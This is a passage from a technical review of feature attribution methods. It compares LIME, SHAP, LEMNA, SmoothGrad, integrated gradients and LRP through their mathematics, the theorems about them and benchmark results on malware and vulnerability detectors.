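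LIME removes image patches called superpixels, which are connected areas of similar colour. Grouping pixels this way keeps the number of queries manageable. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so a least-squares fit with one coefficient per pixel would need at least that many masks. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives LIME's defaults as 50 superpixels and 1,000 masks.

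The drawback of superpixels is their low resolution. With 50 superpixels, the average one covers about 1,000 pixels, four times the area of a Grad-CAM cell in VGG-16. All pixels in a superpixel get the same score, so the score cannot distinguish the object from the background when a superpixel contains parts of both.

LIME's region boundaries also depend on a segmentation algorithm that uses no information about the model. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that this segmentation fails on noisy images, partly covered objects and patterns such as zebra stripes, and lets the user draw the regions by hand. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared several algorithms on biological images and found that the default, quickshift, was the least suitable. An algorithm that makes small, evenly sized regions did best, but it might do worse where the relevant areas are large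 and uneven.

Replacing a superpixel with its average colour causes a problem similar to using a black baseline in integrated gradients. The average colour of a uniformly black ball is black, so "removing" the ball changes nothing and its score is close to zero. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that this happens with any superpixel that resembles its replacement. Using grey instead would hide the ball but make the picture look unnatural. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* therefore fills the gaps with plausible content from an image generator.

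The presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain a prediction based on a property of the whole image, however the superpixels are chosen. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

Newer black-box methods have the same trade-off. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide photographs into 64 regions and build on a search that repeatedly adds the region that raises the class score most. Ranking all 64 this way takes 2,080 queries. One of their two methods starts with larger groups, which makes the early search more stable, but they acknowledge that a group can mix parts of the object with background. The other samples masks made of a fixed number of small regions, and later samples favor regions that appeared in the best masks.

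### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) starts from a definition of the right scores and then looks for ways to compute them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use the Shapley value. If v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the group S are present, and M is the number of features, feature i scores

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

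The sum runs over all groups S that leave out i. The bracket is what i adds to S, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For f, x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and x₂ has the same score.

Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties:

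- **Local accuracy:** the scores and the output with no features present add up to the model's output, which is conservation.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input scores zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every group, its score does not fall.

LIME can violate conservation. Garreau and Mardaoui tested it on an artificial model that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. When the shape was spread over p superpixels, each scored about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. With five superpixels, the scores are 1/16 each and add up to 5/16, although removing the superpixels lowers the output by 1. The Shapley values would be 1/5 each, which add up to 1.

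Computing Shapley values exactly requires an output for every possible group, which for 20 features means more than a million. Lundberg and Lee's solution, KernelSHAP, samples groups and fits a linear surrogate as LIME does, but it has no complexity penalty and gives a mask that keeps k features the weight

π(k) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

C(M, k) is the number of masks that keep k of the M features. With these weights, a fit to all the masks returns exactly the Shapley values. In *SoK*, a review of explanation methods in security, Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) point out that the weights do not depend on closeness to the original input. The table compares these weights with the default weights in LIME's image software for an input with four features.

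| Features kept | LIME's weight per mask | KernelSHAP's weight per mask |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Infinite |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.0003 | Infinite |

The infinite weights force the surrogate to match the model exactly when all features are present and when none are. In practice, the software sets β₀ to v(∅), the output with no features, and requires the scores to add up to f(x) − v(∅). For f, the two scores must add up to 1. The masks that keep one feature have equal weights and equal outputs, so the fit gives each feature a score of 0.5.

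KernelSHAP always includes the mask that removes everything, so it cannot return (0, 0) for f as LIME can. But this prevents an all-zero explanation only if removing everything changes the output. Warnecke and colleagues show an all-zero SHAP explanation for a harmless Android app. Removing features rarely made their detector classify an app as malicious, so the regression had almost no change in output to fit.

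### What SHAP counts as a missing feature

The Shapley formula doesn't specify how to compute v(S), and most models cannot run with features missing. The simplest choice is to fill in missing features with a fixed baseline, as in the calculation for f. KernelSHAP more commonly replaces them with values from a set of background examples and averages the outputs, which multiplies the number of queries by the number of examples. If the background for f is the four inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the average output is 0.75 with no features fixed, and fixing either feature at 1 raises it to 1. Each feature then scores 0.125, the same as with expected gradients.

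Lundberg and Lee's own definition instead averages only over values that are likely given the features that are present. They treat features as independent to make the computation easier, but this assumption can matter a great deal when features are correlated. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two are always equal in the data, half the time 0 and half the time 1. At (1, 1), independent replacement gives x₁ a score of 0.5 and x₂ 0. The original definition gives each 0.25, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. This is a reasonable description of the data, but if precision means matching what the model used, x₂ should score zero.

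### SHAP with white-box access

"SHAP" can therefore mean either the Shapley values themselves or an algorithm that estimates them, and not all of these algorithms are black-box methods. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes versions for linear models, decision trees and neural networks, which are generally much faster than black-box versions but less flexible. Two of them use a neural network's internals.

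DeepSHAP runs DeepLIFT with several background examples as references and averages the scores. According to *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025), this takes one backward pass per background example, whereas KernelSHAP samples many groups of features. GradientSHAP implements the expected gradients method of Erion and colleagues.

GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP can give values that differ from the Shapley values even when they compute their own formulas exactly. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5, but GradientSHAP gives 1 and 0 however many samples it draws. DeepSHAP also gives 1 and 0 if the network computes the minimum with a single ReLU, because it applies DeepLIFT's Rescale rule to the ReLU. KernelSHAP gets the exact values with only four queries, so the black-box method is more precise in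 this example, at least if Shapley values are the goal. With hundreds of features, KernelSHAP can query only a tiny fraction of the groups of features, and its sampling error may exceed the systematic error of the white-box versions.

A result for "SHAP" is evidence about black-box methods only if the experiment used KernelSHAP or a similar algorithm. Warnecke and colleagues used KernelSHAP. Bhusal and colleagues list SHAP and GradientSHAP as separate methods.

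### LEMNA

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) designed LEMNA, a black-box method for security software. They considered LIME unsuitable because it assumes that the model is roughly linear near the input, which they believed was untrue of most complex networks, and because it treats features as independent. A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and bases its output on combinations of neighbouring elements. In a product review, for instance, the explanation should be the phrase "not worth the price" rather than the word "not".

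The LEMNA paper also objects to white-box methods because analysts often use pre-trained models without having all their details, and because many explanation methods were designed for convolutional networks, which are less common in security. The second objection does not apply to gradients or LRP, which Warnecke and colleagues later ran on a recurrent network.

LEMNA removes random features as LIME does, usually for 500 samples. It then fits a mixture of K linear models instead of one:

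y = π₁(β₁ · x + ε₁) + … + π_K(β_K · x + ε_K)

Each β is a list of coefficients, each π is the share of one linear model in the mixture, and each ε is random noise. The fit minimises the difference between the mixture's predictions and the network's outputs, subject to a constraint called the fused lasso for every linear model k:

|β_k2 − β_k1| + |β_k3 − β_k2| + … + |β_kM − β_k(M−1)| ≤ S

A small S forces neighbouring features to have similar coefficients, so they tend to rank high or low together. The expectation maximisation algorithm starts from a guess, then alternates between assigning each sample to one of the linear models and refitting the models under the constraint until little changes. LEMNA then selects the linear model that best approximates the network near the input and ranks the features by its coefficients.

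Two linear models can fit all four masks of f perfectly. One has coefficients of 1 and 1 and fits the masks that keep at most one feature. The other fits the full input, and its coefficients must only add up to 1. If S is close to zero, those two coefficients must be nearly equal, so each feature scores about 0.5. If S is large, (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit just as well, so the starting guess can determine which feature gets the credit.

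Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA with K = 6 on two tasks. In the first, recurrent networks located the starts of functions in compiled programs, given sequences of up to 200 bytes. They set S to 0.0001, so no two coefficients in a linear model could differ by more than that, though the coefficients are themselves small because bytes take values up to 255. The second task was to detect malicious PDF files from 135 features with no natural order. For this they set S to 10,000, which is practically no constraint.

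| | LIME | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|
| Error in approximating the network, function starts | 0.15–0.18 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Error in approximating the network, PDF malware | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The lower error is weaker evidence than it looks because a mixture of six linear models has about six times as many coefficients to adjust as a single model. The table also gives the error of the whole mixture, while the explanation uses only one of its parts.

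The removal tests are more direct. When the five bytes LEMNA scored highest were removed from each sequence, the networks kept their original answer in at most 25% of cases. On PDF malware, LIME did no better than choosing features at random. LEMNA's explanations also made sense to specialists. In one example, the most important evidence for the start of a function was the row of padding bytes that compilers often insert just before it.

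Guo and colleagues compared LEMNA only with LIME and random selection, though they noted in a footnote that SHAP was very slow and did worse than LIME. They did not test any white-box methods. Warnecke and colleagues tested them a year later and found that LEMNA was on average less accurate than both LIME and the white-box methods.

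## What the mathematics says about the two groups

Some white-box and black-box methods converge to the same scores, so access to the gradient changes only how much computation these methods need. When two methods give different scores, it is usually because they compare the input with different altered inputs, and black-box methods often agree with white-box ones. Sarpong and Commey list five choices that define an attribution method, none of which is access to the model: what a missing feature means, the baseline, the path, the distribution of perturbed inputs and the rule for conserving the output.

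### SmoothGrad and continuous LIME

The closest match is between SmoothGrad and a version of LIME called continuous LIME (C-LIME). C-LIME adds normally distributed noise to the features, queries the model on each noisy copy and fits a linear function to the outputs by least squares. The slopes of that function are the scores. Unlike ordinary LIME, C-LIME doesn't remove parts of the input, weight the samples by closeness or penalise complexity.

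Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that the two methods have the same expected scores if they use the same noise. For independent noise with standard deviation σ, both give feature i

cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ²

where a is a noisy copy of the input and cov is the covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities vary together.

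For C-LIME, this is the standard formula for a least-squares slope. For SmoothGrad, it follows from Stein's lemma. The covariance between a normally distributed input and a function's output equals σ² times the function's average slope, so dividing by σ² gives the average slope, which is what SmoothGrad computes. The lemma requires normal noise and a function whose slope exists almost everywhere and has a finite average size. ReLU networks meet this condition despite their kinks.

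For the two-neuron network at (1, 1) with σ = 0.5, the covariance between the noisy x₁ and the output is 0.019. Dividing this by the noise variance, 0.25, gives C-LIME's score of 0.076, which matches SmoothGrad's score but doesn't require computing a gradient.

Sarpong and Commey describe SmoothGrad as the exact gradient of a blurred model, whose output at each point is the average of f over the noise. This holds only if the slopes are averaged with their signs. Many published SmoothGrad maps average absolute values instead, and the match with C-LIME doesn't extend to them.

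The methods differ in how many samples they need. Let d be the number of features, ε the acceptable error, δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it and G the largest possible size of the gradient. Agarwal and colleagues show that these sample sizes are enough, where C stands for an unspecified constant in each case:

- **SmoothGrad:** n ≥ C × (G/ε)² × ln(d/δ)
- **C-LIME:** n ≥ C × d × ln(d/δ) / min(εσ², εσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖, 1/σ²)², for outputs between −1 and 1

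Increasing the number of features from 100 to 50,176, the number of pixels in a small photograph, multiplies SmoothGrad's bound by 1.8 and C-LIME's by about 900, with δ = 0.05 and everything else fixed. These are upper bounds, so the true gap could be smaller. But C-LIME needs at least d + 1 outputs to fit a constant and a slope for each of d features, while a single backward pass gives the slopes for all of them.

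The difference hardly matters when there are few features. On small networks with 2, 11 and 15 input features, SmoothGrad and C-LIME gave nearly identical explanations at about 100 samples, far fewer than the bounds suggest, though SmoothGrad's scores still stabilized faster. For C-LIME, the run-to-run instability that researchers have measured in black-box methods is sampling error that more queries would remove.

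### LIME on images and integrated gradients

Ordinary LIME hides superpixels instead of adding noise, which brings it closer to integrated gradients. Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what its scores converge to for a linear model. If pixel u has weight λᵤ, value ξᵤ and replacement value ξ̄ᵤ, a superpixel's score is

the sum of λᵤ × (ξᵤ − ξ̄ᵤ) over its pixels.

For a linear model, if the baseline is LIME's replacement image, integrated gradients gives each pixel a score of exactly λᵤ × (ξᵤ − ξ̄ᵤ), where λᵤ is the pixel's weight in the model, ξᵤ is its value in the original image and ξ̄ᵤ is its value in the replacement image. LIME's score for each superpixel is then the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels.

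For other models the match is approximate, and it weakened as the networks became more complex. Garreau and Mardaoui compared the five highest-scored superpixels from each method on 1,000 images per collection. They measured overlap as the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, the overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with 12 layers. On larger photographs it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for Inception V3, so the lists typically shared two or three of their five superpixels. Random lists would have overlapped by about 0.05.

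Some of the disagreement may come from numerical error, since LIME used 1,000 masks and integrated gradients only 20 steps. But the methods also test different inputs. LIME hides some regions completely, while integrated gradients fades the whole picture at once, and a nonlinear network can respond differently to these changes.

The comparison also doesn't show which method is better. LIME has a clear advantage on a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Its output changes only in jumps, so its slopes are zero almost everywhere and integrated gradients returns only zeros.

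### One linear fit, several neighbourhoods

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extends this comparison to eight methods and shows that each fits a linear function to the model near the input. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use (the neighbourhood) and in how they measure the linear function's error (the loss). In black-box methods the loss compares the linear function's outputs with the model's, and in white-box methods it compares their slopes.

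| Neighbourhood | Methods that match outputs | Methods that match slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Input plus normal noise | C-LIME | SmoothGrad, and the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero |
| Whole input scaled by a random number from 0 to 1 | None of the eight | Integrated gradients, and gradient times input if the number stays close to 1 |
| Input with some features set to zero | LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | None, because an on/off mask has no slope |

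For a linear model, C-LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient return the weights themselves, while LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients return each weight times the feature's value. If a feature has a weight of 2 and a value of 3, its score is 2 in the first group and 6 in the second. Both groups contain white-box and black-box methods.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the worst error of the best possible linear fit. It therefore makes little sense to ask for the most faithful explanation without specifying which altered inputs matter.

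They illustrated this with a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, with a smaller change counting as better. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. Because the results depended on the choice of perturbation, it is hard to judge white-box methods in general from any single removal test.

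The framework does not cover Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT or guided backpropagation, and it covers LRP only where LRP reduces to gradient times input. The argument that white-box access only makes explanations easier to compute is therefore strong for methods that need only gradients, but largely untested for methods that use weights and activations in other ways.

### When Shapley values and integrated gradients agree

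Integrated gradients also has a counterpart in the theory behind SHAP. Sarpong and Commey point out that its formula is the Aumann–Shapley value, a rule for sharing costs among quantities that can vary continuously. The ordinary Shapley value is a feature's average contribution when whole features are switched on in a random order. If each feature is instead divided into a huge number of tiny slices, and the slices are switched on in a random order, nearly the same fraction of every feature is on at any moment, so the input moves along the straight line from the baseline. The total contribution of a feature's slices, averaged over the possible orders, is its integrated gradient.

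| Function and input | Baseline | Shapley values | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ at (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| x₁x₂ at (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.67 and 0.33 |

The two methods agree whenever the function is a sum of terms that each either depend on a single feature or multiply different features together without squaring any of them. They can also agree by symmetry, as they do for the two-neuron network at (1, 1).

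Shapley values and integrated gradients disagree on x₁²x₂ because Shapley values depend only on the outputs with each feature either present or at its baseline. When those values are 1 and 0, x₁² equals x₁, so the square has no effect. Integrated gradients also uses the points in between, where a change in x₁ affects the output twice as much as an equal change in x₂. Neither answer is an estimate of the other, so better access to the model wouldn't reconcile them. For x₁x₂, the two methods give the same answer, but changing the baseline changes it completely.

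### What twenty redundant features cost

The cost difference is easiest to see when many features are redundant. Take a model with 20 features,

f(x) = min(1, x₁ + … + x₂₀)

and explain its output at the point where every feature equals 1, with a baseline of zero. The output is 1, and any one feature would be enough to keep it there. By symmetry, the Shapley values and the integrated gradients are both exactly 0.05 per feature.

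For a LIME-style method that keeps each feature with probability one half, only one mask in 2²⁰, or about a million, changes the output. A run with 500 masks has roughly a 0.05% chance of including that mask. Otherwise, it assigns zero to all 20 features.

Using more masks would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't solve the problem, because the score would still converge to a value close to zero. Garreau and Mardaoui show that if all masks have equal weight, a feature's score converges to twice the difference between the average output when the feature is present and the overall average. Here that limit is 2/2²⁰, or about 0.000002.

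Integrated gradients moves all the features from 0 to 1 together. Their sum reaches 1 when each feature is at 0.05, so the slope is 1 for the first twentieth of the line and 0 for the rest. With 64 steps, each measured at its midpoint, three points fall in that first twentieth, so every feature scores 3/64, or 0.047. The scores add up to 0.94, but the output rose by 1, so the sum check reveals the error. With 10 steps or fewer, integrated gradients would also return zeros, but the check would show that the scores account for none of the rise in output.

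| Method | Model runs | Score per feature | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME-style fit, 500 random masks | 500 outputs | 0 in 99.95% of runs | 0 |
| LIME-style fit, unlimited masks | Unlimited | 0.000002 | 0.00004 |
| Integrated gradients, 64 midpoints | 64 gradients | 0.047 | 0.94 |
| The same slopes, estimated from outputs | 1,344 outputs | 0.047 | 0.94 |
| Exact value | – | 0.05 | 1 |

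The fourth row shows that gradient access isn't essential. The black-box user could get the right answer here by choosing better inputs. Nudging each feature in turn at all 64 midpoints takes 64 × 21 = 1,344 queries. The same procedure would take about 3.2 million queries for a photograph of 50,176 pixels, which is impractical.

KernelSHAP can't return all zeros here because it forces the scores to add up to 1. For the same reason, checking the sum doesn't test its accuracy. By a rough calculation, 500 independently drawn masks would give a typical error of about 0.07 per feature, which is larger than the score itself, and the scores would still add up to exactly 1. Software can reduce this error by choosing the masks more evenly.

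### The impossibility theorems

Even exact scores may not answer a user's question. For example, a rejected loan applicant might want to know whether a slightly higher income would help, and a doctor might want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a classifier's output. Both questions are about how the output changes when one feature changes slightly.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that scores from some popular methods cannot reliably answer such questions. The result applies to any method that satisfies conservation and a form of linearity. This form of linearity means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

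They also assume that the feature can vary around its current value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range the user is asking about. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, a condition that reasonably large ReLU networks meet.

One feature is enough to show the idea. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare

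A(x) = x and B(x) = 3x − 4 × ReLU(x − 0.5).

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so conservation requires a score of 1 for both. But at x = 1, A is rising, while B is falling after peaking at a value of 1.5. A user who sees only the score can't tell whether to raise or lower the feature. The general proof extends this result to any input, any two local behaviours and any score by adjusting the function outside the range of interest to produce the required score.

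No rule for reading the scores is therefore better than guessing in the worst case. Suppose a rule correctly identifies any given rising model with probability at least p, and any given falling model with probability at least q. Then p + q is at most 1, and a coin flip already gives a sum of 1.

The proof doesn't depend on how a method computes its scores, so it applies equally to integrated gradients and SHAP, with or without white-box access. It doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which lacks conservation and gives 1 for A and −1 for B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always detect whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change, though it can fail for larger ones.

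Their experiments on five tabular and three image datasets produced a similar split. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test of whether a feature should go up or down, or whether the model was sensitive to it. Gradients, SmoothGrad and a LIME variant with normal noise did much better on some tabular datasets. On images, all the methods were close to guessing. Both the better group and the worse group included white-box and black-box methods.

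### Replies to the theorems

Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy the two properties in the theorem, and this limits what a user can infer from their scores. Sarpong and Commey therefore misstate the result when they say it shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

This also suggests the most direct defence of the two methods, which is that a score of 1 for both A and B correctly explains why the output differs from the baseline output. The mistake is to read the score as a guide to the effects of small changes. This defence is sound, but it rules out a common use of these scores. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patient survival.

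Another reply is that the theorem covers the worst case, and real networks may behave better than the constructed ones. The experiments are evidence against this reply, but they don't refute it because they used small networks and a handful of tasks.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what extra knowledge would make an explanation useful. They call an explanation informative if, on a random sample of inputs, it rules out some pattern of predictions that the prediction being explained would have allowed on its own. The plain gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, because adding a tiny wiggle to a linear function can give it any slope at one point without changing its predictions at the sampled points. SHAP is likewise uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

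Gradients and SHAP both become informative for simpler models. Gradients are informative if there are known limits on their size and on how fast they can change, and SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth. Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations should come with information about the model's stability. Their proofs concern tabular data, and they leave images to future work.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model directly instead of using attribution. To test whether ten watermark pixels matter, one changes them many times and watches the output. In their example, about 20,000 queries detect a 1% change in output with over 90% probability and no false alarms. This requires only black-box access, but the guarantee assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change. A finite number of queries can't establish that limit, because the output might spike between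 the tested points. Someone with the weights can calculate such a limit, but for deep networks it is often too loose to be useful.

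## Comparisons on malware, vulnerability and intrusion detectors

Much of the evidence that white-box methods are more precise comes from security software. In a comparison that Warnecke and colleagues first published in 2019, integrated gradients and LRP did best on average in a removal test, ahead of LIME, LEMNA and SHAP. But LIME beat the plain gradient on average and matched integrated gradients on one of the four detectors. Most of LIME's deficit came from a detector with up to 520,000 input features, which LIME scored from only 500 queries.

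### The detectors and the methods

Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt four published detectors, which cover the main types of network in security software.

| Detector | What it looks for | Network | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android malware | Fully connected | Thousands of yes/no features, such as permissions | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | Malicious PDF files | Fully connected | 135 yes/no features of the document | 99.4% |
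| DAMD | Android malware | Convolutional | The app's raw instructions, up to 520,000 | 94.9% |
| VulDeePecker | Vulnerable C and C++ code | Recurrent | 50 tokens of source code | 90.8% |

Warnecke and colleagues ran three white-box methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients with 64 steps (256 on VulDeePecker), and LRP with the epsilon rule and ε = 0.001. The black-box methods were KernelSHAP, LIME and LEMNA, the last two with 500 masked copies of each input. The study left out DeepLIFT because the researchers considered it too similar to integrated gradients. It also left out class activation maps because they need a convolutional layer at the end of the network, which is rare in security.

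It also provides little evidence about the value of seeing the weights. In a ReLU network, the epsilon rule with such a small ε gives almost the same scores as gradient times input, so the good results for LRP mostly show that access to gradients is useful.

The study's six criteria were a removal test, sparsity, whether a method can return a degenerate explanation, stability between runs, run time and robustness to attack. For robustness, Warnecke and colleagues relied on published attacks instead of running their own, and rated all six methods as weak.

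### Removing the highest-scored features

The removal test deletes the k features that the explanation method scored highest, then records the detector's new score for the original class. Deleting a feature means setting it to zero in Drebin+ and Mimicus+, replacing an instruction with one that does nothing in DAMD, and replacing a token with a vector of zeros in VulDeePecker. Warnecke and colleagues plotted the detector's score against k and measured the area under the curve. A smaller area means the score fell sooner, so the method had found features that the detector relied on.

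| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 0.431 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.454 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.582 |
| Plain gradient | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.600 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.702 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.823 |

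Integrated gradients had the smallest area on three detectors and came within 0.003 of LIME on VulDeePecker. On average, it was 26% better than LIME and 48% better than SHAP, the worst method. Warnecke and colleagues use the SHAP comparison when they describe it as up to 48% better.

They attribute the difference between the groups to internal information that black-box methods lack. The plain gradient also used this information, but its average was slightly worse than LIME's. It beat LIME on three detectors, but its result on VulDeePecker was bad enough to outweigh them. The black-box methods also varied widely. LIME's average was 0.241 better than SHAP's, a larger gap than the 0.151 between integrated gradients and LIME. In this test, the choice of method within a group mattered at least as much as the choice of group.

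The number of input features seems to explain much of LIME's deficit.

| Detector | Features per input | LIME's area minus that of integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 50 | −0.003 |
| Mimicus+ | 135 | 0.051 |
| Drebin+ | Thousands | 0.134 |
| DAMD | Up to 520,000 | 0.420 |

Sampling error would produce this pattern, because 500 outputs cannot determine thousands of coefficients. DAMD accounts for about 70% of the average gap. Without DAMD, LIME averages 0.469 and integrated gradients averages 0.409.

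Four detectors with different architectures are too few to show whether sampling error causes the precision gap between white-box and black-box methods. Sampling error can't easily explain why SHAP and LEMNA did poorly on VulDeePecker, which has only 50 tokens per input. Giving LIME more queries would test directly whether the gap closes, but Warnecke and colleagues used 500 throughout. The gap matters in practice whatever its cause, since fitting one coefficient per instruction in the largest DAMD app would take more than half a million queries.

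The way the test deletes features is unlikely to have put LIME at a disadvantage. LIME also masks features by setting them to zero, so the test measures almost the same thing that LIME tries to estimate.

### Sparsity, stability and run time

White-box methods had a clearer lead on the other measurements. The table shows averages over the four detectors.

| Method | Sparsity | Overlap between runs | Seconds per explanation |
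|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.30 |
| LRP | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.013 |
| Plain gradient | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LIME | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| SHAP | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |
| LEMNA | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |

Sparsity measures how many scores lie close to zero. It matters in security because an analyst can't check thousands of instructions at a glance, as they could a photograph. For one app from the GoldDream malware family, 14 instructions had a rescaled score above 0.2 with LRP, compared with 2,048 with LEMNA. LEMNA's count is higher partly because of its constraint on neighbouring features. Sparsity doesn't measure precision, however, since a method that always picked one irrelevant instruction would be extremely sparse.

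Warnecke and colleagues measured the overlap between three runs, using each run's top ten features (the top 50 for DAMD). On DAMD, LIME's lists shared 4% of their features, or two instructions out of 50, and SHAP's shared 0.7%. Scores this unstable can hardly be precise, which fits the poor removal results on that detector. On the other three detectors, LIME's lists shared between 45% and 48% of their features. LIME still matched integrated gradients in the removal test on VulDeePecker, so an unstable method can still find features that matter.

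The run times are for an ordinary processor. Warnecke and colleagues write that integrated gradients and LRP take less than 50 milliseconds, but their measurements for integrated gradients average 300 milliseconds, or about 110 on a graphics card. For LRP, their summary table lists 50 milliseconds, but the times for the four detectors average 13.

LIME's measured time is shorter than that of integrated gradients, but it covers only the regression and leaves out making the 500 masked inputs and running the detector on them. LEMNA was clearly slower than integrated gradients, averaging more than 11 minutes per app on DAMD and taking about an hour for the largest one.

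### When masking never changes the verdict

Black-box methods can also fail to return a usable explanation. Warnecke and colleagues found that LIME, SHAP and LEMNA need the detector to put some masked copies of an input in the opposite class, and set the minimum at 5% of the copies. The share of inputs below this minimum was 66% for Drebin+, 45% for DAMD, 14% for Mimicus+ and 7% for VulDeePecker. These figures average 33%, although the paper's text gives 29%.

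Almost all of these failures involved harmless inputs, like the app for which SHAP returned only zeros. Only a few features, such as permission to send text messages, make an app look malicious, so masks often hide them, whereas many more features make an app look harmless. About 98% of the malicious or vulnerable inputs reached the 5% minimum, compared with 48% of the harmless ones. Analysts can therefore usually get an explanation for an alarm, but often not for a file the detector let through.

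These percentages count inputs for which too few masks changed the class, not inputs whose explanations were actually empty. The detector's numerical score can vary even when the class stays the same, so a regression on that score might still produce a non-empty explanation.

White-box methods can also have this problem, although Warnecke and colleagues treat several of them as immune by definition because the methods compute scores directly from the weights. For the two-neuron network at (1, 1), the plain gradient and LRP's basic rule both return (0, 0), which is a degenerate explanation. Such exact cancellation is probably rare in a large network.

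### What the detectors had learned

The explanations showed that all four detectors relied partly on features unrelated to security. For Mimicus+, the two most important signs of malware were counts of JavaScript elements. JavaScript appeared in 88% of the malicious PDFs and 6% of the harmless ones, so an attacker might escape detection by avoiding it. Other high-scoring features, such as the number of US letter-sized boxes in the document, had no plausible connection to malware.

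Drebin+ used a touchscreen requirement, a launcher entry and internet permission as signs that an app was harmless, although malicious apps often have them too. To identify malware, it relied on more sensible features, including permission to send text messages, which some Android malware uses to run up charges. When applied to DAMD, LRP and integrated gradients highlighted the same instructions in every GoldDream app, which belonged to a function that intercepts text messages and calls.

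The detector VulDeePecker gave weight to semicolons, brackets and equals signs, which suggests that it had overfitted its training data. In one example, a program copies 100 characters into a buffer with room for 50. LIME highlighted the copying command, which causes the overflow, while integrated gradients highlighted an earlier command that only fills the source text with the letter C. A programmer would prefer LIME's explanation, but it may not be the more precise one, because a detector that relies on semicolons may well have relied on the wrong command too. The highlighted code alone isn't enough to tell which method described the detector correctly.

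### Explaining a copy of the detector

Someone without access to a detector can train a surrogate network to imitate it and then apply white-box methods to the surrogate. Warnecke and colleagues tested this by training surrogates on the predictions of Drebin+ and Mimicus+, using networks with one, two and three layers of 200 neurons. They then ran LRP on each surrogate and compared its ten highest-scored features with those from the original detector.

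The surrogates shared about 70% of the top ten features with the original network for Drebin+ and about 55% for Mimicus+. For Drebin+, the surrogates shared more with each other, about 85%. Networks trained to give similar outputs can therefore still differ in their LRP scores, and an explanation of a surrogate may describe patterns found only in the surrogates.

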